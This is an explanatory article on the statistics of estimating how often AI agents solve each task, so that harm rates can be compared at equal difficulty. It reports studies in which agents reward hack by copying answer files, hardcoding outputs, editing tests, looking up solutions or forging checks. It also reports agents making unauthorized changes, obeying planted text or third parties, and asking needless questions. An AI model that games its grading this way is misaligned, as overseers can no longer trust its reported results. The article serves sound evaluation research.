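# Estimating how often an AI agent solves each task, in order to compare harm rates at equal difficulty

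## Why harm rates are compared on tasks of equal difficulty

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps. At each step it takes an action, such as running a command, editing a file or clicking a button, and uses the result to choose the next one. Researchers measure how safe an agent is by giving it many tasks and checking each attempt for harmful actions, such as deleting data without permission or tampering with the test that grades its work. The agent's harm rate is the share of attempts that contain at least one harmful action.

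Harm rates depend on how hard the tasks are for the agent. A weak agent struggles with more tasks than a strong one, and agents often do more harm when they struggle. The weak agent can therefore look more dangerous even if the two would behave alike on tasks they found equally hard. One remedy is to compare the agents only on tasks that each of them solves about equally often. Researchers then have to estimate how often each agent solves each task, which takes many attempts, and the estimates are still noisy.

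### Runs, harmful actions and solve probabilities

A run (or rollout) is one complete attempt at a task from a fresh starting state. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a run in which o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, had to search a 50-megabyte server log for certain identifiers. Doing this honestly takes roughly eight tool calls. The agent instead listed the directory, found the grading software's file of precomputed answers, and copied them in two calls. Thaman's monitoring software flags any read of the folder containing that file, so the run counts as harmful.

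Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets a good score by exploiting a weakness in the grading rather than by doing the task. Most of the evidence below concerns reward hacking, which is also the kind of harm one would most expect to rise with difficulty, since an agent that can't solve a task may cheat instead. An agent that leaks private documents, by contrast, might do so as readily on an easy task as on a hard one.

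Two runs of the same agent on the same task can end differently, because the model picks its words partly at random and small early differences grow. Success therefore has a probability, which Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, define for a fixed task, grader and agent configuration. If each run scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, the solve probability, p, is the average score the agent would get over endlessly many runs. This number is fixed but unknown, and it depends on the agent as well as the task. Milletarì and Kundu compare a task to a school assignment, which has an intended level but is harder for some students than for others.

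The agent configuration is the model together with its tools, prompt, sampling settings, step limit and harness, which is the software that carries the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. The value of p is tied to this whole configuration rather than to the model alone because changing only the harness can change p a great deal. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, kept the model and the tasks fixed and altered only how the harness shortens old tool output and how it responds when work stalls. With little room in the model's context window, complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169 software-repair tasks. On the physical tasks of *Embodied First Exam* (2026), such as preparing a lunch box, changing the harness changed a model's success rate by up to 12 percentage points.

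Success rates on individual tasks can change even when the average hardly does. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, ran the model Qwen3.8-Flash in two harnesses on the same 570 cases, with three runs per case in each. Average success was 62.1% in one harness and 59.3% in the other. But when they counted a case as solved if at least two of its three runs succeeded, 134 cases, nearly a quarter, were solved in only one harness (75 in the first and 59 in the second). Some of these differences are due to chance. If the agent solves a case half the time in both harnesses, there is a 50% chance that the case will be counted as solved in only one of them.

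*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) addressed the same question more carefully. It fitted a statistical model to 29,923 runs by 54 models in 13 harnesses (also called scaffolds) on nine benchmarks. It estimated an 84% probability that the choice of harness shifts success on particular tasks more than the choice of model does, after allowing for overall differences. This evidence isn't conclusive, but it suggests that measuring difficulty in one harness and harm in another is risky, because tasks that are equally difficult in the first harness may not be in the second.

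A single ranking of the tasks from easy to hard, reused for every agent, cannot replace measuring p separately for each one. In *Embodied First Exam*, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon between them solve 64 tests that GPT-6 Astra, another of the three strongest agents, fails. The agents do share a rough ranking: of the 69 tests that at least one of the five weaker agents solves, the three strongest solve 65.

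### How two models that behave alike get 8% and 15.5%

Suppose each task is either easy or hard for a given model. Two models each do harm in 5% of their runs on tasks that are easy for them and in 20% of their runs on tasks that are hard for them. They differ only in ability, with 80% of the tasks being easy for the strong model and 30% for the weak one. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to other numbers like them.

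| Model | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Harm on easy | Harm on hard | Overall harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 20% | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| Weak | 30% | 70% | 5% | 20% | 15.5% |

The strong model's overall rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. The weak model's is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 20% = 15.5%. Someone who sees only these overall rates would conclude that the strong model is about twice as safe, and might credit its safety training.

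The mix of tasks can even reverse a comparison. Suppose the strong model causes harm 40% more often than the weak one at every level of difficulty, in 7% of easy runs and 28% of hard ones. Its overall rate is then 11.2%, still below the weak model's 15.5%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and they usually handle it by stratifying, which means comparing the models within each level of difficulty.

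The overall rate still matters to a company that plans to give exactly this set of tasks to one of the two models, because the rate of harm it gets will be 8% or 15.5%, depending on the model. Comparing at equal difficulty shows whether one model takes harmful actions more readily than the other when both are equally likely to succeed. This comparison is most important when the tasks are about to change. People tend to give stronger models harder work. If the strong model above is given a set of tasks of which only 30% are easy for it, its harm rate rises from 8% to 15.5% with no change in its behavior.

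One objection to this method is that tasks matched by success rate can still differ in other ways. The tasks that a strong model solves half the time are probably longer than those a weak model solves half the time, and may offer more chances to do damage. The best experiments on difficulty deal with this by making the honest work harder without changing the opportunity for harm.

### Does harm really rise with difficulty?

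The simplest way to make a coding task harder in steps is to shorten its time limit. In one experiment, four models from 2025 had to write a Python function that sorts lists of up to 10,000 numbers. The limit shrank at each level until, at 0.1 milliseconds, no Python program could meet it without cheating. Each model made six runs per level, each with a different combination of threats and prohibitions in the prompt. No model cheated at the two feasible levels. In 12 runs each at the two impossible levels, GPT-5 mini cheated 12 times, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 10 times each, and Llama 4 Maverick twice.

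This ladder has almost no tasks between p near 1 and p = 0, because sorting a list is trivial for all these models until it becomes impossible. On the impossible tasks, an honest solution has p = 0 for every agent, so the models can be compared at equal difficulty without estimating p. But behavior on these tasks may be a poor guide to behavior on tasks that an agent solves half the time. It also seems sensitive to the experimental setup. When the experimenters softened the prompts' wording and added some runs, Claude Opus 4's count fell from 10 to 1.

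Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, filled in the middle. They planted two ways to cheat in text-based games, a hidden file with the solution and a bug in the game's source code, and wrote software that detects any use of either. They then set five levels of difficulty in three games:

- In Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word, the allowance fell from six guesses to two.
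- In Tower of Hanoi, the number of disks rose from three to seven, which raises the shortest solution from 7 moves to 127.
- In the 15-puzzle, a sliding-tile game, the number of random moves that scramble the board rose from 5 to 50.

Five models each played every game at every level 10 times, for 750 runs in all. The share of runs in which a model cheated rose steadily with difficulty for most models in most games.

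With only ten runs per cell, a single run moves the rate by 10 percentage points, so the common direction of the curves is stronger evidence than the height of any one curve. The curves are good evidence about each model on its own, because seven disks are surely harder for a model than three and the planted cheats were available at both levels. They are weak evidence about differences between models. Five disks may be routine for one model and nearly hopeless for another, so if the second cheats more at that level, a greater tendency to cheat and a lack of skill explain the gap equally well. Roth and colleagues set the levels by the parameters of the games, which does not ensure that two models have the same p at a given level.

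They also varied how hard it was to cheat. In Wordle, they hid the solution file at six levels of depth, from a location named in the prompt to an encrypted file in a crowded directory tree. Cheating fell as the file became harder to reach. So an agent's harm rate seems to depend on how much effort it takes to solve the task honestly compared with cheating, and two tasks with the same p can have quite different harm rates if the cheat is easier to find in one of them.

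Thaman tested 13 models on workflows closer to office and engineering work, such as data cleaning and log analysis. Each step came in a standard and a hard variant. The hard variants had more data, decoys, tighter budgets and stricter checks, but both variants offered the same shortcuts. The median honest solution took 12 tool calls on the standard variants and 23 on the hard ones. All 13 models had a higher rate of exploits on the hard variants. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3, from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With 40 task instances per model in the main evaluation, the smallest increases are weak evidence on their own, but chance is unlikely to explain an increase in all 13 models.

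Results on the same benchmark suggest that difficulty leaves much of the difference in exploit rates unexplained. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 88.5% of the standard tasks and used exploits on none, while o3 succeeded on 87.9% and used exploits on 11.8%. Because their success rates are so close, the gap in exploit rates looks like a real difference in disposition, which is what a comparison at equal difficulty should reveal. However, Thaman lets a run count as both correct and exploitative. If every one of o3's exploits produced a correct answer, its success rate without exploits could be as low as 76%, and the tasks would have been harder for it than they appear.

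In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for a reason why difficulty might lead to cheating. They had models write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, with no cheating in any of them, and extracted the direction in the model's activations that separates the two kinds of story. In Qwen3.6-27B, working on impossible coding tasks, the signal along this direction rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the activations' overall size in the ten turns before the model cheated, and barely changed in runs without cheating. Subtracting a moderate amount of the direction cut cheating on one task from 97% to 39%, while the model still recognized that the tests were impossible to satisfy.

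If that account is right, an agent's own accumulating failures push it toward cheating, and difficulty should be held equal relative to the agent. But the account is incomplete, because 73% of the Qwen runs without a cheat at some point reached the signal level at which other runs cheated. In GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model from OpenAI, the signal was as high in honest failures as in cheating runs. Two models at the same p may respond to failure quite differently.

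Harm can also fall as tasks get harder, because an agent needs some competence to do damage, and one that doesn't know how to proceed may do nothing. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, removed the screenshots from 200 cases. The average share of cases in which agents failed to do anything useful rose from 35.3% to 77.0%, and the share of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%. Almost all of the apparent gain in safety came from inaction. Among the cases where agents did act, the unsafe share was roughly 20% with screenshots and 18% without, calculated from the averages. Comparing harm rates at equal difficulty helps here too, since it keeps us from mistaking an agent's inability to do a task for safety.

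### When a benchmark stays fixed and models improve

The 8% and 15.5% in the example could also belong to an old model and its successor. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) ran into this problem with real models in *EvilGenie*. They gave agents 154 hard programming problems, with test cases the agents could read and edit, and recorded how often the agents reward hacked by hard-coding the expected answers or changing the tests. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, reward hacking declined as the models solved more of the problems. The newer models may be better aligned, or they may cheat as readily as the old ones when they get stuck but get stuck less often. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that the cheating now happens on harder tasks instead.

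Their data provide weak evidence of this. In nine of the 154 problems the tests are flawed, mostly because they accept only one of several valid answers, so honest work often fails. OpenAI's coding agent Codex hardcoded answers in 4 of these 9 problems and in 1 of the other 145. Anthropic's Claude Code did so in 3 of the 9 and 3 of the 145, and Google's Gemini CLI in 2 of the 9 and none of the 145. Nine problems is a very small sample, and a flawed test is an unusual kind of difficulty because hardcoding the expected answer may be the only way to pass. The ten-minute limit may also have ended some runs before the agent discovered it was stuck. Settling the question would require giving the newer models problems that are as hard for them as the old problems were for their predecessors, and that requires knowing p.

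### What a study has to estimate

A stratified study sorts tasks into bins by solve probability, for example a bin from 0.2 to 0.8, and compares harm rates within each bin. This requires the solve probability p of every task for every agent configuration, the bin that contains each p, and the harm rate of each agent in each bin. Researchers can't observe any of these directly. They estimate p with the observed pass rate, which is the number of successes divided by the number of runs, and use it to assign each task to a bin. They then count the harmful runs in each bin. Because the pass rate can differ from p, some tasks are assigned to the wrong bin, and their runs are counted there.

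The usual description of the noise is the binomial model. It treats the n runs of a task as independent, each with the same probability p of success, like n tosses of a biased coin. The probability of exactly k successes is then

P(k successes) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

A single run, scored 1 or 0, has variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent runs divides the variance by n, so the observed pass rate has variance p(1 − p)/n, as Milletarì and Kundu set out. Its standard error, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true p, is the square root of that:

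standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

If an agent's true success rate on a task is p = 0.7, the standard error of the rate observed over 10 runs is √(0.7 × 0.3/10), or about 0.145. An observed rate of 0.6 or 0.8 is therefore unsurprising. In about 15% of such experiments, the agent succeeds 9 or 10 times, and the task is placed above the 0.2 to 0.8 bin where it belongs. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs, so 40 runs reduce it to about 0.072. The same formula applies to harm, with the harm rate in place of p. In a cell of the game experiments where the true rate of cheating is 30%, ten runs again give a standard error of about 14.5 percentage points.

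The standard error formula contains p, which is unknown, so researchers usually substitute the observed rate. This is unreliable when the observed rate is near 0 or 1. Ten successes in ten runs give an estimated standard error of zero, as if p were certainly 1. Yet an agent with p = 0.95 gets ten out of ten about 60% of the time, and an agent with p = 0.8 does so about 11% of the time. The formula also assumes that runs are independent, which can be false, for example when a server fault affects several runs at once or a provider updates the model halfway through the study.

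This noise makes observed pass rates vary more across tasks than the true probabilities do. Even if every task had p = 0.7, ten runs of each would produce pass rates from perhaps 0.4 to 1.0, and someone sorting the tasks into bins by pass rate would label some "easy" and others "hard" although all are equally difficult. If those tasks were run again, the extreme rates would tend to move back toward 0.7, an effect called regression to the mean.

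## Deciding what counts as solved, what counts as harm, and where the bins lie

Before researchers can place a task in the 0.2 to 0.8 bin, they have to decide what counts as a success, whose successes set the difficulty, which version of the task to run and what to do when a run crashes. Each choice can move tasks between bins. If they choose after seeing the results, they may, even unintentionally, pick the definitions under which the models differ most, so it is safer to write the rules down before the first run.

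### Should a cheated pass count as a solve?

Many benchmarks record a pass whenever the final answer is right, however the agent got it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty challenges from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles in which the agent must find a hidden string, the flag, and checked how the agents got their answers. The agents could search the web, and many looked up published solutions or searched their own sandbox for the flag. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the challenges on average, but only 26.1% without any sign of cheating.

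If every pass counts as a solve, the behavior under study can change which bin a task falls into. Suppose an agent solves a task in 15% of the runs in which it works honestly, but cheats in 40% of its runs, always successfully. Its pass rate is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.49, so the task goes into the middle bin. An equally able agent that never cheats has a pass rate of 0.15, so the same task goes into its hard bin. The cheating agent's hard bin is therefore missing some of the tasks on which it cheats most.

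Kouremetis and colleagues recommend reporting clean solves alongside passes. Using clean solves to estimate p removes this error but can make the estimate too low, because a cheated run counts as a failure even if the agent could have solved the task honestly. If our agent is honest in 60% of its runs on another task and solves it in 30% of those honest runs, its clean solve rate is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the task moves from the middle bin to the hard one.

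A third rule leaves cheated runs out and computes the success rate over the rest. In these two examples it gives the right answers, 0.15 and 0.30, but only because the imaginary agent cheats at random. A real agent may cheat mostly in runs that are going badly, and then the remaining runs make the task look easier than it is.

The three rules can give very different success rates. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 challenges, 8 of them cleanly, and tried to cheat on 15. Its success rate is 83% if every pass counts, 35% if only clean solves count, and 100% over the eight runs in which it didn't try to cheat. When the prompt told it to solve the challenges legitimately, it solved 20 cleanly, so it seems able to solve most of the challenges it had passed by cheating. With the same instruction, Qwen 3.6 Max went from 7 clean solves and 5 cheated passes to 6 clean solves and 2 cheated passes,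 which suggests that it had cheated on challenges it couldn't solve. Each model made only one run per challenge, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two such sets of runs can differ by about four challenges by chance, much less than Opus 4.8's increase from 8 clean solves to 20.

For a study of cheating, the best estimate of p probably comes from runs in which the agent cannot cheat, or is at least strongly told not to. An instruction is easy to add, but it is part of the agent configuration and may affect honest work too. Claude Opus 4.8's clean solves fell from 20 to 14 under a sterner prompt that threatened automatic failure.

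Whichever rule a study adopts, someone has to read the transcripts. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes agents that wrote mock solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check. They did this most often on open-ended tasks with no automatic check to expose the fake.

### Recording harm separately from success

A run can succeed and do harm at the same time. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) describes a task in which the agent must send $200 to each of eight coworkers. The first payment goes through, but the server returns an error that doesn't indicate this. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 checked its payments and then paid the other seven coworkers. In another, it sent the first payment again, so one coworker got $400. Both runs passed all eleven of the task's success checks, because every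 coworker had received at least one $200 payment.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often agents meet the user's goal but also make unauthorized changes. Its benchmark, SABench, has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with a list of the changes the user has authorized. Software replays every change the agent made, checks whether the requested result is there, and separately flags any change that isn't on the list. In one task, the user asked for a reply to a client's complaint, and four of the 11 models also commented on a related internal ticket. Those runs met the goal but still count as harmful. Of all the runs that met the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized change.

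Much of that figure comes from 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as forwarding Alice's email when two of her emails fit the description. The agent should ask before doing anything, so these tasks have no goal to check, and the software marks the goal as met in every run. On the other 156 tasks, only 4.1% of the successful runs included an unauthorized change. In a stratified study, the ambiguous tasks would have p = 1 for every model and fall in the easiest bin, where their 38.8% harm rate would make easy tasks look more dangerous than they are. Tasks without a real success condition have no useful solve probability and should be left out of the bins.

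The harm rate also depends on how harm is defined. SABench's default definition gives 15.2% over all runs. The rate falls to 13.3% if extra changes to an item the agent was allowed to edit don't count, and to 7.6% if only changes visible to outsiders count. Both alternatives rank the models similarly to the default, with rank correlations of at least 0.83. Comparisons between models may therefore hold even if the definition is debatable, but the absolute rates mean little unless the definition is given.

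Researchers also have to decide whether failed attempts count as harm. Kouremetis and colleagues include them and find cheating in 33.0% of runs with no instruction against it. Counting only runs that passed by cheating gives 15.4%. Including failed attempts seems better for comparing how readily models do harm, because otherwise an agent that tries to cheat and fails looks as safe as one that never tries. For estimating damage, only completed harm should count. A keyword search isn't enough to detect either attempted or completed harm. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, a simple text scan missed 77% of the unsafe actions that a full reading found.

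An agent can also have a low harm rate because it does very little, as the experiment with phone agents and missing screenshots showed. SABench therefore counts unnecessary questions as well as unauthorized changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the fewest unauthorized changes, but on clear tasks it had the highest rate of apparently needless questions (17.3%) and the lowest success rate.

### Whose difficulty?

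Estimating p for every model on every task takes many runs. Fewer are needed if each task's difficulty is measured once, with a panel of reference models, and then used for every model. *MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) did this for 256 tasks on a simulated phone. It ran eight reference models and sorted the tasks into four tiers by the models' average success rate and average progress, meaning the share of subtasks completed. The table gives the rules for the tiers and the success rates of three models, the first two of which were on the panel.

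| Tier | Panel's average success | Panel's average progress | Tasks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | AutoGLM-Phone-9B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | at least 75% | at least 75% | 20 | 97.5% | 86.2% | 71.2% |
| L2 | at least 25% | at least 50% | 73 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 12.3% |
| L3 | above 0% | at least 25% | 83 | 63.3% | 9.6% | 0.6% |
| L4 | all remaining tasks | all remaining tasks | 80 | 21.9% | 1.9% | 0.3% |

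Every model does worse in each successive tier, so the tiers do track difficulty. But on L2, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro succeeds 93.2% of the time and Qwen3-VL-4B 12.3%, so comparing their harm rates within that tier is not a comparison at equal difficulty. The same problem arises when comparing models at a single level of the game experiments.

The tiers also depend on the panel of reference models. When Wu and colleagues repeated the sorting with only four of the eight models, L2 grew from 73 tasks to 99 and L3 shrank from 83 to 58.

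Reference tiers are still useful for finding which model does more harm on a fixed group of tasks, where every model has the same opportunities for harm. Sorting tasks by each model's own p compares how readily the models do harm, but the same bin then contains different tasks for different models.

For models of similar ability, the two approaches are nearly equivalent. UI-Venus-1.5-8B and GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Think succeed on 15.4% and 15.1% of the MobileGym tasks, and their success rates differ by at most nine percentage points in every tier. GUI-Owl changed something unrelated to the task in 14.1% of its runs, compared with 7.7% for UI-Venus. The difference in ability probably explains little of that gap.

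One could also keep only the tasks that fall in the same bin for both models, so that the tasks are identical as well as equally hard. I expect this to work well for two similar models and badly for a strong and a weak one, which may share almost no middle-bin tasks.

A panel of models can rate more than one kind of difficulty. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) ran seven models on 12,279 planning tasks and computed, for each task, the share of models that failed to produce a workable plan and, separately, the share that failed on safety. The number of extra actions a safe plan required had almost no relation to how hard a workable plan was to find. Two tasks with the same p can therefore require quite different amounts of extra work to complete safely. Similarly, the hidden solution files in the Wordle experiment made cheating easier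 or harder without changing the puzzle.

### Measuring ability on a copy without the hazard

An agent that notices the danger in a hazardous task and stops has failed the task, so caution lowers its pass rate and makes the task look difficult for it. One solution is to estimate the pass rate p on a twin task, a copy with the hazard removed, and measure harm on the original.

In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built safe twins of harmful tasks for agents that operate a computer through its screen. They started from 150 rules, each describing harmless facts that together make an action harmful. In one example, the agent receives an email request to book a spa session for Mei. According to Mei's client record, she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, and the session's page lists the hot tub at 40 °C. The agent can recognize the danger only by combining information from both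 pages. In the twin, the tub is at 32 °C, so the same clicks are safe.

Each rule also has three versions that state the danger outright in one sentence, placed in the user's instruction, in the email, or in the instruction as a quotation from the email, for a total of five versions. Zhou and colleagues put the fact about the person in four different places, which gives 600 scenarios and 3,000 tasks. They ran each task once per agent configuration and checked the website's log to see what the agent had booked.

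A low harm rate is better evidence of caution when the agent also finishes most of the twins. GPT-6.1 Sol at high reasoning effort made the harmful booking in only 0.2% of runs, but it finished just 24.2% of the twins, mostly because it ran out of steps. At low effort it made the harmful booking in 3.6% of runs and finished 83.6% of the twins, which is much better evidence of caution. The twins also allow comparisons at roughly equal ability. One build of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash finished 94.4% of the twins without reasoning and 93.0% with high-effort reasoning, but its rate of harmful bookings fell from 70.9% without reasoning to 17.5% with it. Since its ability on the twins hardly changed, reasoning itself seems to have made the agent safer.

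Lia and Dipta used twins to find out what each of several hazards does. Their benchmark, BACKDROP, builds on AppWorld, a simulated world of nine apps for email, payments, shopping and so on. They kept the 206 scenarios whose success checks can detect a change in the apps, with three instances of each, for 618 tasks. From every task they made a twin with no hazard, up to four copies with one hazard each, and a compound copy with all of the hazards. The hazards are:

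- a message from someone other than the user, such as a friend, asking the agent to change part of the task;
- text planted in a record that tells the agent to do something unrelated;
- a request to make a change in an app that the task doesn't involve;
- a server error that leaves it unclear whether an action went through.

This produced 3,678 variants, since a few tasks could not include every hazard. All variants of a task share the same instruction and correct result. In most scenarios, Lia and Dipta added a sentence telling the agent to read the user's messages, so that it would come across the hazards, and added the same sentence to the twin. They checked that an agent that does nothing fails every variant. Each run gets one verdict on success and a separate record of harmful behavior.

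Across 16 models, the average pass rate was 69.5% on the twins and 31.3% on the compound copies. The ranking also changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra had pass rates of 92.4% and 90.8% on the twins, but 27.5% and 72.5% on the compound copies. Sorting the hazardous tasks by each model's success on them would make many look hard for Gemini and easy for Astra.

Which measure is better depends on why the pass rate falls. When an agent obeys the friend instead of the user, the final result is wrong and the run fails, so the harm itself causes the failure. Using that pass rate to measure difficulty would partly adjust away the harm being studied, so the twin is clearly the better choice. But a hazard can also make the task itself harder. The models lost 7,162 passes to the server error relative to the twins. In 5,187 of these cases, the agent had mishandled the error, for example by paying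 twice. The other 1,975 involved no such mistake. Some of these are surely due to chance, but the error probably made some tasks harder to finish. Weaker models also lost a larger share of their passes. So p on the twin can differ from p under the hazard, and by different amounts for different models.

Twins are most convincing when the hazard barely changes the work, as when the water temperature changes from 40 °C to 32 °C. For a study of cheating, the natural twin is the same task with the shortcut blocked, but it can be hard to block only the shortcut. Turning off web access on the Cybench challenges would stop agents from looking up solutions, but it would also make the twin harder than the original by stopping them from reading documentation, which Kouremetis and colleagues allow as honest research.

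Twins need their own runs, but this keeps the runs that set the bin separate from those that measure harm. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, drops a pair if the agent fails the twin, whatever the agent did on the risky version. This excludes tasks the agent can't do and tasks it needlessly refuses. With only one run of each twin, however, a task with p = 0.5 would have an even chance of being dropped.

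### Bin edges and ties

A wide bin holds more tasks, but their difficulty varies more. Suppose two models each do harm in 16% of runs on tasks with p = 0.3 and in 8% of runs on tasks with p = 0.7, and both kinds of task fall in the 0.2 to 0.8 bin. If three quarters of the strong model's tasks in that bin have p = 0.7 and the rest have p = 0.3, its harm rate there is 0.75 × 8% + 0.25 × 16% = 10%. If the weak model has the opposite mix, its rate is 14%. The models do harm equally often at equal difficulty, but their rates in the bin differ by four percentage points because their mixes of tasks differ.

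Splitting the bin at 0.5 would remove the difference in this example, but each split leaves fewer tasks per bin and puts more tasks near an edge, where a little noise can misplace them. With ten runs per task, the standard error is about 0.145 at p = 0.7, so bins 0.1 wide would sort tasks mostly by noise. Two to four bins seem reasonable to me for most studies, with the same edges for every model.

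Ties between a pass rate and a bin edge matter because pass rates can take only a few values. An agent with p = 0.8 succeeds in exactly 8 of 10 runs 30% of the time. The task lands in the middle bin 62% of the time if a rate of exactly 0.8 counts as inside it, and 32% of the time if it counts as outside. A simple solution is to choose edges that no pass rate can equal. With ten runs, edges of 0.25 and 0.75 prevent ties, because a tie would require 2.5 or 7.5 successes. With four runs, the same edges produce ties, so the edges and the number of runs should be chosen together. The number of runs should also be the same for every model. Lia and Dipta ran 13 models four times and three models once, which is fine for comparing averages. But a model with one run per task can only have pass rates of 0 and 1, so its middle bin would be empty.

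### Tasks known to be impossible

A task that no agent can complete honestly should have its own category, separate from the hard bin. A good agent should say that such a task is impossible and stop, instead of continuing to try as it would on a hard task. In an example from *Just Do It!?* (2025), an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 was asked to find a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago, and it sorted the videos by date and scrolled endlessly. Success also means something different on impossible tasks, because any reported success must involve an unintended shortcut, as *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out.

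Evaluators should judge whether a task is impossible from how it was built, because repeated failures are weak evidence and may only reflect a weak agent. *V³AST-Bench* settles this before testing any agent. It counts a task as feasible only if someone has demonstrated a permitted solution, and as blocked only if there is both an explicit argument for why the constraints rule out such a solution and a demonstrated way to stop without harm.

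*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) makes impossible tasks automatically. It collects successful runs from several agents, finds the tools that all of them used, and removes those tools. This takes little effort and probably works most of the time, but an agent might still find a route that none of the earlier runs took. For a study that treats every success as a cheat, I would also want an explicit argument that each task is impossible.

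In *V³AST-Bench*, the twin of a blocked task may include the permission that the original lacks, making only the twin solvable. Sorting tasks by p on the twin could then put an impossible task in the easy bin.

### Keeping the runs comparable

The agent configuration and the provider that serves the model should stay fixed for the whole study. The step limit should be generous, so that p depends little on its exact value. Zhou and colleagues allowed 40 steps for tasks that take 10 to 12 at best, and Lia and Dipta allowed 70, which fewer than 1% of runs reached. Time limits are riskier, because a slow provider leaves the agent time for fewer steps. Kouremetis and colleagues stopped runs after 30 minutes or 1,000 steps, so a busy server could in principle have made a challenge harder.

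A run that reaches the step limit should normally count as a failure, since the limit is part of the configuration. Researchers should set aside and replace a run that ends because the server went down, since it isn't evidence of the agent's ability. Zhou and colleagues follow roughly this rule, though they also set aside runs whose output their software couldn't parse, which is more debatable because the model produced that output. Some cases are hard to classify. With one of the prompts against cheating, Grok 4.20 ended 18 of its 23 Cybench runs within six messages, and Kouremetis and colleagues excluded all 23 as invalid. If the model was refusing to do the task, the short runs were arguably failures.

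Researchers must not rerun only the failures. If an agent with p = 0.5 gets a second try whenever it fails, it appears to succeed 75% of the time. Lia and Dipta retried individual calls to a model when the connection failed, but never reran a failed task to get a pass. Crashes can bias the results even under a fair rule, because longer runs have more time to crash and hard tasks tend to take longer, so the number of crashed runs is worth reporting for each model and bin.

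Finally, the runs should be independent. Each needs a fresh copy of the environment, so that files or messages left by one run can't affect the next. It also helps to mix the order of models and tasks rather than do all the runs of one task back to back. A temporary problem with the provider's service will then cause a few failures on many tasks, instead of so many on one task that it looks impossible.

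## How many runs it takes to place a task in a bin

Suppose a study sorts tasks into three bins by pass rate: below 0.2, from 0.2 to 0.8 inclusive, and above 0.8. A task that the agent solves 10% of the time belongs in the lowest bin. But if the researchers run it five times, a single success gives an observed pass rate of 0.2 and puts the task in the middle bin. The chance of at least one success in five runs is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

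With n runs, a task from the lowest bin lands too high whenever it has at least 0.2n successes. The chance of misclassification is the sum of the probabilities that the binomial model gives to these counts:

P(wrong bin) = sum of P(k successes) over all k ≥ 0.2n.

For a task in the middle bin, the sum runs over the counts below 0.2n and above 0.8n instead. The table gives the results, which are calculated rather than measured.

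| True p | Correct bin | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs | 50 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | below 0.2 | 23% | 8.6% | 1.6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.10 | below 0.2 | 41% | 26% | 13% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.15 | below 0.2 | 56% | 46% | 35% | 21% | 11% |
| 0.30 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 17% | 15% | 11% | 4.0% | 0.9% |
| 0.50 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 6.3% | 2.1% | 0.3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

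The bins are symmetric, so the rows for 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30 also apply to 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.70.

Five runs are enough to place a task with p = 0.5 fairly reliably, but they are more likely to put a task with p = 0.15 in the wrong bin than in the right one. Even with 100 runs, that task is misplaced about one time in nine. Extra runs don't help at all for a task with p = 0.2, which is exactly on the lower edge of the middle bin. It belongs in that bin, but its chance of being placed below it is 38% with 10 runs and 46% with 100. One such mistake matters little, since a task with p = 0.19 is almost as hard as one with p = 0.21. Placing a task with p = 0.05 in the middle bin is a worse error, and 20 runs nearly eliminate it.

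### The planning rule

A quick way to choose the number of runs is to ask how far p lies from the nearest edge, measured in standard errors. Call this distance d. If d equals z standard errors, then d = z × √(p(1 − p)/n), and solving for n gives

n = z² × p(1 − p) / d².

The value of z sets the risk of error. With z = 1.645, an estimate that follows the normal bell curve lands on the wrong side of the edge about 5% of the time. For p near 0.2, p(1 − p) is about 0.16, and the rule gives these numbers:

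| Distance from the edge | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 11 |
| 0.10 | 43 |
| 0.05 | 173 |
| 0.02 | 1,082 |
| 0.01 | 4,330 |

As with the standard error, halving the distance takes four times as many runs, which soon becomes too expensive.

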